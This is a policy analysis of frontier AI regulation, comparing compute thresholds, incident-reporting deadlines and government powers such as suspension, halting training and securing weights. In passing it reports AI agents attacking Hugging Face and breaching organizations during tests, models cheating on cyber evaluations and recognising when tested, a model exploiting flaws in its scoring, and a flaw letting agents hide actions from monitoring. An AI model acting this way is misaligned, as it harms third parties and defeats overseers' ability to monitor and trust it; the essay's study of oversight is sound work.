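A developer can estimate the computing power a model will need before training it, but the figure is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with fewer operations. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. CSIS cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of why legislators worried about this. An earlier version of RAISE had a separate category for distilled models, but the final text dropped it.

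SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act also apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A specialized model for designing proteins could help someone make a biological weapon more than a chatbot could, and still fall outside all three. The thresholds don't account for capabilities a company gains after training by letting a model reason for longer or running hundreds of copies together.

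Outsiders often can't tell who is above the threshold. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. The real number is probably higher, because most leading developers no longer publish how much computing power they use. So when a company hasn't published a report, a journalist can't easily tell whether it has broken the law or has no duty to report. The FRONTIER Act would help a little by requiring the Commerce Department to publish a list of registered large developers.

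Laws differ in how far they let governments correct a bad threshold. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 as posing a systemic risk, which brings it under the stricter duties. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. That would make sense only if dangerous abilities needed more computing power over time, but better training methods tend to reduce the amount needed.

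The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, measures computing power in dollars instead. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Larkfield's run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then cost about $167 million, and the bill would cover it. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $83 million, and the bill would not cover it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, which could correct for falling prices.

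### Company size

SB 53 and RAISE also use their $500 million revenue test to determine who must send summaries of internal use. The FRONTIER Act includes spending in its test and defines a large developer as one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

A laboratory that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and earned $100 million in three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not in California or New York. A test that includes spending is better for finding dangerous models, since a company can train one long before it sells much. But a laboratory that sells nothing would not count as "large" under any of the three texts, though it would still have to report incidents.

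### What a report contains and who receives it

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a California incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same information, and the FRONTIER Act would require similar information and let the Commerce Department add to it. An official deciding whether to act would also need to know whether the model is still running, who else has a copy and whether the developer can shut it down.

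*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much fuller system. Developers would report current and upcoming training runs, safety test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, incidents, and near misses, in which harm almost happened. Larkfield's pathogen result would belong in such a report even though nothing had gone wrong yet.

Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments see the details of training and deployment, which are commercially sensitive. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but a developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive anyone else's. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more capable.

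The proposal is mainly meant to help people who can use the information in technical work. A biosecurity researcher could suggest a better test, for example, and a rival developer could check its own model for the same fault. The general public would benefit only indirectly.

Kolt and colleagues also thought a government recipient needed good information security, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Current recipients vary on these points. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which has experience of disasters but not of frontier models. New York's go to a new AI office inside the state's financial regulator. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and let state attorneys general opt in to receive copies of incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would send reports to the Department of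 Homeland Security, which already handles cyberattacks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could redact its published model report, as in California, but would have to send the full version to the Commerce Department. This would serve both kinds of reader fairly well, since the public would learn that Larkfield had found a biological risk and officials would see the one-in-twenty figure.

### Thresholds and deadlines compared

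The table covers three existing sets of rules and two House bills. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the exact deadlines come from its code of practice, which companies can choose to sign.

| Law or bill | Model threshold | Company threshold for incident reports | Incident deadline | Does loss of control count if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
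| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | None | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Generally no |
| RAISE (New York) | More than 10^26 operations | None | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Generally no |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10^25 operations, or designation | None | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, if it causes a serious cybersecurity breach or other listed harm |
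| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | None | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Training compute worth more than $100 million | $500 million a year from the system | 15 days | Yes, in listed forms |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Suppose a Larkfield engineer finds logs on a Monday that strongly suggest the model broke into another company, and an internal investigation confirms it ten days later. Under the FRONTIER Act and RAISE, the 72 hours probably start on the Monday, when the company learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, Larkfield could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, which would give it another 15 days from then.

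An official who may have to act quickly is better off with an incomplete report within days than a polished one a month later. Developers can fairly object that an early report will contain mistakes, but all three texts let them correct it later.

The 24-hour rule has a flaw in California and New York. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and both states count stolen weights as one only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a terrorist group stole Larkfield's weights and threatened to use them within a week, Larkfield might have no duty under either law to report the theft while there was still time to prevent an attack. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for both stolen weights and loss of control.

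Even where the rule applies, the urgent report may go to a police force that knows little about AI, and California's emergency office might not receive the ordinary report until two weeks later.

### The 2026 incidents and the deadlines

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

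If every rule in the table had covered the attack, and the deadlines had run from July 20, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, the EU code's five-day deadline on July 25, and the 15-day deadlines on August 4. OpenAI made its public statement before all of them. The longest delay was the nine days between the start of the attack and the discovery of its source, and none of these deadlines would have shortened it.

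Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. But these rules require the developer of the model to report, not the victim. Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act, but a victim may not know that an AI model was involved, and officials are required to review only developers' reports.

Discovery took much longer in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A Medicare portal was accessed on June 18, the access was discovered in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. Even if the access was discovered on August 1 and reported within 72 hours, officials would have heard nothing for more than six weeks. A 72-hour deadline would have expired no later than September 3. A 15-day deadline would have allowed a report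 on September 10 if the discovery came on or after August 26.

Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. Ordinary incident reports go to American or European offices. California and New York may forward theirs, but neither has to, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments as possible recipients.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest tests, but these dates don't show whether Anthropic would have met a reporting deadline, because they don't show when it discovered the breaches. An incident report might not show this either. SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act all require the date of the incident, but none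 lists the date of discovery, which an official would need in order to check whether a report was late.

Whether these cases must be reported also depends heavily on definitions. The injury test that kept the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53 would generally exclude the other cases too, and RAISE has the same test. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, although it doesn't define that term. Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify. If a model attacks a real company because a human set up the test badly, the developer could say that it never lost control and simply pointed the model at the wrong target. The same question would decide whether Google had to report the breaches during its tests. The EU code avoids much of this argument because a serious cybersecurity breach counts whatever caused it.

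The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. According to Anadolu Agency, its triggers include a model pursuing a goal its developer never intended, which could describe the Hugging Face attack. But the bill applies to companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It might therefore cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model in the attack, but not the more capable model that worked with it, which was unreleased and had no customers.

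A shorter deadline would do little to help developers discover incidents sooner. Requiring them to monitor models during training and testing, as OpenAI asked California to do after the attack, would help more, especially if they also had to keep the logs. Lawmakers could also require reports of near misses, as Kolt and colleagues suggested. If an agent tried to leave its test environment and a filter stopped it, officials would hear about the attempt before another agent succeeded.

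## How a report becomes a finding that a model is unsafe

Suppose Larkfield's pathogen result reaches a government office in November, a month before the planned release. Somebody there has to read the report, find out how Larkfield ran the test, and probably repeat it. An official then has to decide before the release date whether one attempt in twenty is too many, and the evidence has to be good enough to survive a challenge. Lawmakers have written detailed rules about what a developer must send and far fewer about these later steps.

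### Reading the report and asking questions

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers file. It doesn't require the office to review their quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, so an official could leave those unread without breaking any rule. The law also gives the office no express power to send questions back. If Larkfield writes that it assessed its internal risks and found them acceptable, an official can ask for the test results but cannot require Larkfield to provide them.

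Follow-up questions matter because a first report rarely contains everything the reader needs. How alarming the one-in-twenty figure is depends on who the novices were, how long they had, which steps they completed and how often a comparison group succeeded without the model. If novices with only a search engine succeed in one attempt in twenty-five, Larkfield's model adds one success per hundred attempts, whereas it adds five if they never succeed without it.

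The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule was better designed in this respect, since it gave developers deadlines for answering the government's questions.

### Who tests the model

An official who doubts the answers can ask someone else to test the model. In the US, that job falls mainly to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The two jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in 2024. Neither body can stop a release or make a developer hand over a model.

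Government testers and developers often measure different things. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters switched off. This shows what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got around the filters. Larkfield tested its model with every safeguard on, which is closer to what a customer would experience. Both results can be accurate, so an official needs to know which kind of test a report describes.

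The result also depends on how much computing power the tester uses. AISI found that raising the limit during a test changes how difficult a task an AI agent can solve. A tester with a small budget could therefore clear a model that a well-funded attacker would find very useful. In July 2026 the institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model has the skill being tested.

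A clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI conceded in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

Testing can be dangerous too. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (attacking a target through software it gets from someone else) and tightened its own security. A law that sends every frontier model to a government laboratory should probably set security rules for the laboratory as well as the developer.

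### What "unsafe" could mean

Once officials trust the figure, they need a standard to compare it with. A law can set a harm threshold, a level of danger that no model may exceed, no matter how useful the model is. It can instead tell officials to weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

American food law contains an extreme threshold for harm. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 and extended to colorings in 1960, forbids any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in male rats through a process that the agency said doesn't occur in humans. A rule like this is easy to apply and hard to lobby against, but it can force officials to act on a danger they consider negligible.

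Asbestos regulation shows what can go wrong when an agency must weigh a risk against the burden of reducing it. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Act then let the agency restrict only "unreasonable" risks, and only by the least burdensome adequate method. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, largely because the agency hadn't shown that milder rules would be inadequate. The EPA didn't ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the country until 2024.

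Weighing benefits against risks would be at least as hard for a frontier model. Larkfield could point to signed contracts and to biologists who use its model to design vaccines. The official would have a pathogen test result but no agreed way to turn it into a probability of a pandemic, so thin evidence would tend to favor release. A harm threshold avoids this problem but can leave out relevant context. If a rival's model already gives novices the same help, stopping Larkfield's model protects hardly anyone.

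American proposals differ on whether to consider a model's benefits alongside its risks. California's vetoed SB 1047 prohibited "unreasonable" risk, a word that leaves room for weighing the two. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, includes one definition that refers to the size of a model's anticipated benefits as well as its catastrophic risks. The reviews in the American AI Security Act would concentrate on dangerous capabilities. According to MeriTalk, they would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

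Companies' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, but crossing one doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model the same day. Finding that a model has a dangerous ability is therefore different from finding that it is unsafe to release, and a law needs to specify which finding permits an order.

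The best standard probably depends on what the order would do. The benefits lost in a two-week suspension are fairly small, so a harm threshold is usually enough. A permanent ban could deprive people of a useful tool for years, so officials should have to weigh the model's benefits first.

### Who has to prove it

The law also has to settle who bears the burden of proof. A drug maker has to show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas a government that wants to stop a newspaper from printing a story has to justify the ban to a judge.

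Larkfield holds most of the evidence about its model, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on Larkfield. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use, so if the law required that, the authority could never approve one.

A safety case is one way around this. AISI uses the term for an organized argument that a system is safe to train or use in one specified setting. Larkfield could argue, for instance, that its filters stop novices from completing the hardest steps, and attach the tests that support this. Larkfield would have to defend that limited claim, and the authority would look for flaws in the argument instead of building a case from nothing.

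The strength of proof required matters as much as who must provide it. In an ordinary civil case, the side with the burden must usually show that its claim is more likely than not true. The Toxic Substances Control Act sets a much lower standard for some early steps, requiring the EPA to find only that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. In a 1988 case about chemical testing orders, a federal appeals court interpreted this to mean a more than theoretical basis for suspicion. An official who saw a one-in-four chance that Larkfield's model was seriously dangerous could act under the chemical standard but would lose under the civil one.

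### When the authority does nothing

Officials may also fail to decide in time, perhaps because they are short of staff or don't want to be blamed for either decision. Two American notification systems deal with this in opposite ways.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Officials with doubts can send a "second request", a long demand for documents and data. The companies then generally cannot complete the merger until 30 days after they have substantially complied. In most years the agencies send second requests for only about 2% or 3% of the deals reported to them.

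If the agencies do nothing, the companies can merge. To block the deal, an agency generally has to seek an injunction in federal court. It must show that the merger may substantially lessen competition, which is a matter of probability, and the burden of persuading the judge stays with the agency.

Under this system, officials can let the great majority of notices pass and concentrate on a few. A slow agency also can't block a deal by failing to act. A harmful merger can get through, although the government can still challenge it after the waiting period ends. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued over the purchase in 2020 and lost in November 2025. If it had won, it could have asked the court to split the companies. Nobody can recall model weights that a developer has published, so an agency that wrongly failed to object to an open model would do more lasting harm than one that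 made the same mistake with a merger.

Until 2016, the system for new chemicals had a similar default. A manufacturer notified the EPA 90 days before starting production, and if the agency did nothing, production could begin. Congress reversed this in 2016. The EPA must now make one of three kinds of finding about every new chemical:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk.
- The EPA has too little information, or the chemical may present such a risk.
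- The chemical is not likely to present such a risk.

Only the last finding lets the company go ahead without restrictions. The others require the agency to limit or ban the chemical, and it must not consider costs when judging the risk.

The EPA can extend its review to 180 days. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still can't start production, so a new chemical can't reach the market just because its review is late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA typically finished within 90 days less than 10% of the time. A reviewer with this record could delay Larkfield's December release well into the following year.

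The table shows how these defaults compare with two American plans for frontier models.

| System | What the authority must do to stop the product | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | Persuade a court | The companies may merge |
| New chemicals before 2016 | Act within the review period | The company may start production |
| New chemicals since 2016 | Withhold a favorable finding | The company must keep waiting |
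| American AI Security Act (bill) | Finish the review and make recommendations | The developer may release after the deadline |
| Executive Order 14409 | The order gives it no power to stop a model | The developer may release |

The merger default seems better suited to most frontier models, because new versions come out often and a long delay is expensive. The case for the chemical default is strongest when a developer plans to publish the weights of an unusually capable model, since nobody can undo that release. A law could use both if it clearly defined which models had to wait for a finding.

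### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models, but it leaves out most of the steps between a report and a finding. The text in the Federal Register requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

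That decision identifies the models the government wants to examine. It isn't a finding that a model is unsafe, and the order contains no standard for making one. The decision also considers only cyber capabilities, so Larkfield's model could help a novice make a pathogen and still fall outside the framework if its cyber capabilities were average.

After the government's 30 days of access, the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two choose together. These partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before criminals get a similar one. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The government can therefore reduce the danger without restricting the model. This is a sensible approach to hacking, where a repair often removes the danger. It would do much less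 against a pathogen, because the human body can't be patched the way software can.

The order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could hardly have used the order to require permits, because he would have needed a statute, existing or new, to do so. The order cites no such statute. It also gives little help to a developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation, because it creates no rights enforceable in court.

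The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would take somewhat longer, but a second opinion seems worth having when the method is secret.

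The government can publish the rules for a review while keeping its methods secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the framework with export controls on encryption, for which the government published the key lengths that brought a product under control but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes that the NSA publish the categories of ability that trigger a review. She also wants a maximum review period, with release as the default when it ends, and a written explanation and a right of appeal for the developer. These changes would make the framework much like merger notification.

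### How the framework has worked

The government was influencing releases before it finished the framework. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites a July 8 press report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

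The government therefore delayed a wide release by about twelve days, without publishing a finding or a standard. De Mooy points out that nobody outside knew when the review period had started, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended.

The title of the article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress sums up its argument. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the program a form of involuntary preapproval. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had a strong reason not to, because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

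"Licensing" fairly describes what OpenAI did, but it overstates the government's legal position, since no rule required OpenAI to wait for approval. This was one release, before the framework existed, so it can't show how the government has treated other developers since.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and that it would likely resemble the evaluations already under way. Officials briefed companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. A developer without an invitation would thus have to decide whether to join without seeing them.

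On September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the document, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some basic things that outsiders didn't know. They included which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces aren't independent.)

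The uncertainty about foreign governments could affect AISI, which relies on developers for early access. Outsiders have also lost some of the information CAISI used to provide. A few days after Trump signed the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. In July, however, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

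The framework may still be useful in private. NSA testers could be finding serious flaws that developers then fix before release, but outsiders can't check this. If the government asks Larkfield to hold back a model, Larkfield's customers won't know whether officials found a danger, wanted more time or preferred a competitor.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves the job of finding problems mainly to the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks this again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone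 fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirement. It also has no government-appointed auditor or common test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but for now two companies with similar models could hire different auditors and get opposite results.

Under the accord, Larkfield's outside auditor would assess whether the company's controls were working as intended, but not necessarily whether one success in twenty was acceptable. Any warning from the auditor would go to the board committee, and the board also has a duty to look after the company's business. A conscientious board might well delay the release, but a government that wanted to act would have to learn of the warning some other way.

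Administration officials met the signatories on December 3 to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by then. These promises can be checked, so the accord is somewhat firmer than it was in September, but they only cover setting up the checks and leave open what happens when a model fails one.

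Government guidance from October takes a similar approach. CAISI, which now has a new name built around "super intelligence", worked with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break their operators' controls during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should resume work only if their senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also asked developers to share incidents and near misses, so officials might hear about a problem early, but the company would still decide whether it is safe to continue.

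### Britain's findings on GPT-6 Astra

On September 28, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's job is to evaluate models and bring risks to light, and it cannot order OpenAI to do anything, even after a warning this clear. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI's evidence as a way to inform policy and guide work with developers.

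The finding came out 25 days after OpenAI released the model, though OpenAI may well have heard about the result earlier. OpenAI could change its safeguards in response, customers could limit what they let the model do, and British ministers could call the company, but each response depends on someone choosing to act.

The finding also might not have justified an order, even if AISI had been able to issue one. The attacks took place in simulations, and AISI compared the model with its predecessors, not with a legal limit. That comparison doesn't establish whether a model is acceptably safe.

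Other evaluators asked different questions about the same model. OpenAI assessed whether Astra had reached the company's own capability threshold and concluded that it had. Irregular, a private testing company, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On this evidence, a regulator who had to protect hospitals with old software might call Astra unsafe, while one who cared only about well-defended military networks might not. The three evaluations don't contradict each other, but no public authority had set a standard for deciding from them whether the model was unsafe.

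### What a finding is worth if someone can act on it

Simple arithmetic can show the value of a test. All the figures in this example are hypothetical.

Suppose a model is unsafe with a probability of 2%, and an unsafe model causes $10 billion of harm if it stays in use. Suspending it costs $0.5 billion and prevents the harm. Without a test, the expected loss from leaving the model alone is:

0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

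Suspending it would cost $500 million for certain, so a government with no further information should leave it alone.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The chances of a correct and a false flag are:

Unsafe and flagged: 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

Safe but flagged: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

The test therefore flags a model 6.5% of the time, and the probability that a flagged model is really unsafe is 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25%. At that probability the expected harm is about $2.5 billion, far more than the $0.5 billion cost of a suspension. A government that can suspend a model should do so after a flag. Its expected loss then has two parts:

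Unsafe models the test misses: 0.004 × $10 billion = $40 million

Cost of suspensions: 0.065 × $0.5 billion = $32.5 million

The total is $72.5 million, so the test saves $127.5 million on average. If nobody can act on the flag, the expected loss stays at $200 million, however good the test is.

The developer could suspend the model voluntarily. But suppose it would pay only $1 billion of the harm, because it would go bankrupt or most victims couldn't prove their case. After a flag, it would expect to pay about $250 million. If it bears the full $500 million cost of suspension, keeping the model in use is cheaper for the company, though much worse for everyone else.

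The standard of proof can also make the test worthless. Suspension is worth its $0.5 billion cost whenever the probability of danger is above 5%, because the potential loss is $10 billion. But if the law requires officials to show that a model is more likely than not unsafe, a flag that indicates a 25% probability isn't enough. The government couldn't use its power to suspend the model, and the expected loss would again be $200 million.

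Officials could run a second test. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, two flags would raise the probability to about 84%, enough for the civil standard. Suspending only after both would bring the expected loss to about $80 million, not counting the cost of the second test. That is nearly as good as acting on one flag, provided the harm doesn't happen while the second test runs. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a model that recognizes one test may recognize the next, and two laboratories may overlook the same method of attack.

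Although the test clears 95% of safe models, about three in four flags are false because safe models are much more common than unsafe ones. False alarms account for $24.5 million of the $32.5 million cost of suspensions. The government can reduce the cost of false alarms by acting on the first flag and reviewing it quickly. If a review correctly cleared every safe model in a tenth of the time, and the cost of suspension fell in proportion, the expected loss would drop by another $22 million, to about $50 million.

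## The powers a government needs once a model is found unsafe

That calculation treated suspension as a single action that always causes the same loss. But an official who finds Larkfield's model unsafe could order the company to improve its filter, serve fewer customers, delay the release or do something harsher, and needs a legal power for each. Forbidding only the release may not remove the danger, because Larkfield's own staff can still use the model.

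### Deployment corrections

This line of analysis began with a paper for AI companies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, asked what a developer should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. The paper lists five kinds of correction:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- capping how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering particular abilities
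- forbidding particular uses
- shutting the model down

One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows why a developer might not immediately withdraw a model completely. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users find that AI agents can work without interruption. Some of them use the agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In a second case, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can fix the filters. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but decides attackers could break into their accounts and withdraws the model completely.

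A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that a company can apply these corrections well only if it has set thresholds for using them and monitors the model continuously.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt only with models that are in public use and still under the developer's control. A government also has to deal with models in training, models that only the developer's staff use, and copies held by other people. A developer can correct its own model at any time, but a government needs a statute that lets it act. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act supply some of the necessary powers, and Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would supply others. The US government has used export controls because it had nothing better.

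### Records, inspections and tests

The least intrusive power is to **demand records and require companies to preserve them**. An official needs to know where the model is running, who has copies and what it has done. Companies routinely delete old logs, so the duty to keep them should start as soon as an official sends a notice, before anyone has found the model unsafe. The duty should cover network records as well as the company's own monitoring, because monitoring can miss some of a model's actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

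Officials then need to **inspect and test**. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible American system with in-person inspections and government penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a company's systems with permission. American inspectors generally need consent or a warrant to enter a business, so a law should provide a quick way to get a warrant. Testers need access to the model with and without its safeguards, but they can work on the developer's computers, which avoids creating another copy for someone to steal.

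### Fixes and limits on use

An **order to fix the model** could require Larkfield to bring its pathogen result down from one attempt in twenty to below one in fifty. Ordering a result is usually better than ordering a method, because Larkfield knows more about its own filters. Someone outside Larkfield should still repeat the test. O'Brien and colleagues warn that further training may only steer a model away from dangerous answers and leave the underlying ability in place. Someone who stole the weights might be able to bring it back.

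If a fix will take time, officials could **limit users or uses**. Larkfield could keep serving vaccine researchers it has checked and refuse biology questions from everyone else. This preserves much of the model's benefit, but Larkfield must know who is using the model. That's hard when another company builds an app on it, because Larkfield may not see who uses the app.

Mitch and colleagues propose starting with a corrective plan and then adding graduated penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure of the failure. They designed these steps for companies that break security standards, and a mild first response to such breaches is often reasonable. But an official who finds that a model is helping someone make a pathogen should be able to start with a suspension.

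### Stopping release, internal use and training

A power to **suspend release** lets a government block outside users' access to a model or withdraw access they already have. The developer of a hosted model can cut off access within hours by disabling accounts or stopping the servers, because customers send questions to those servers and never receive the weights. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days.

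O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on those two models yet. If a hospital has built Larkfield's model into its emergency department, suddenly withdrawing it could hurt patients. The paper recommends that developers use their contracts to reserve the right to restrict a model, and that they arrange fallbacks. An official could let such customers return to an older model if it doesn't have the same fault.

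An order on release doesn't stop internal use, because Larkfield's staff can use the model without the public service. They might use it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor, often with access to systems that customers can't reach. Officials therefore need a separate power to **stop internal use**, with an exception for people studying the fault under close supervision so that it can still be fixed.

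The power to **halt training** matters when a model is dangerous before it is finished, or when a developer keeps adding abilities to a model that is already dangerous. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a halt need not destroy their work. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier copy after seeing the model exploit flaws in its scoring, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

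The direct cost is mostly idle chips. Larkfield's run would cost about $167 million at $2 per chip-hour. If it lasts 90 days, a 14-day halt costs:

$167 million ÷ 90 × 14 = about $26 million

Larkfield could reduce this loss by using the chips for something else, though it would probably lose more from reaching the market late. The order should also cover any new training run that would produce much the same model, or Larkfield could start again under another name.

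### The weights and the people who hold them

Officials may also need to **secure or delete weights**. Securing them could mean moving every copy to an offline machine that nobody can open alone. Deletion gives better protection against theft, but it destroys evidence and can't be undone if the finding was wrong. There is some precedent for deletion in a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, in which the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. For a frontier model, it makes sense to secure the weights first and consider deletion only after a full hearing.

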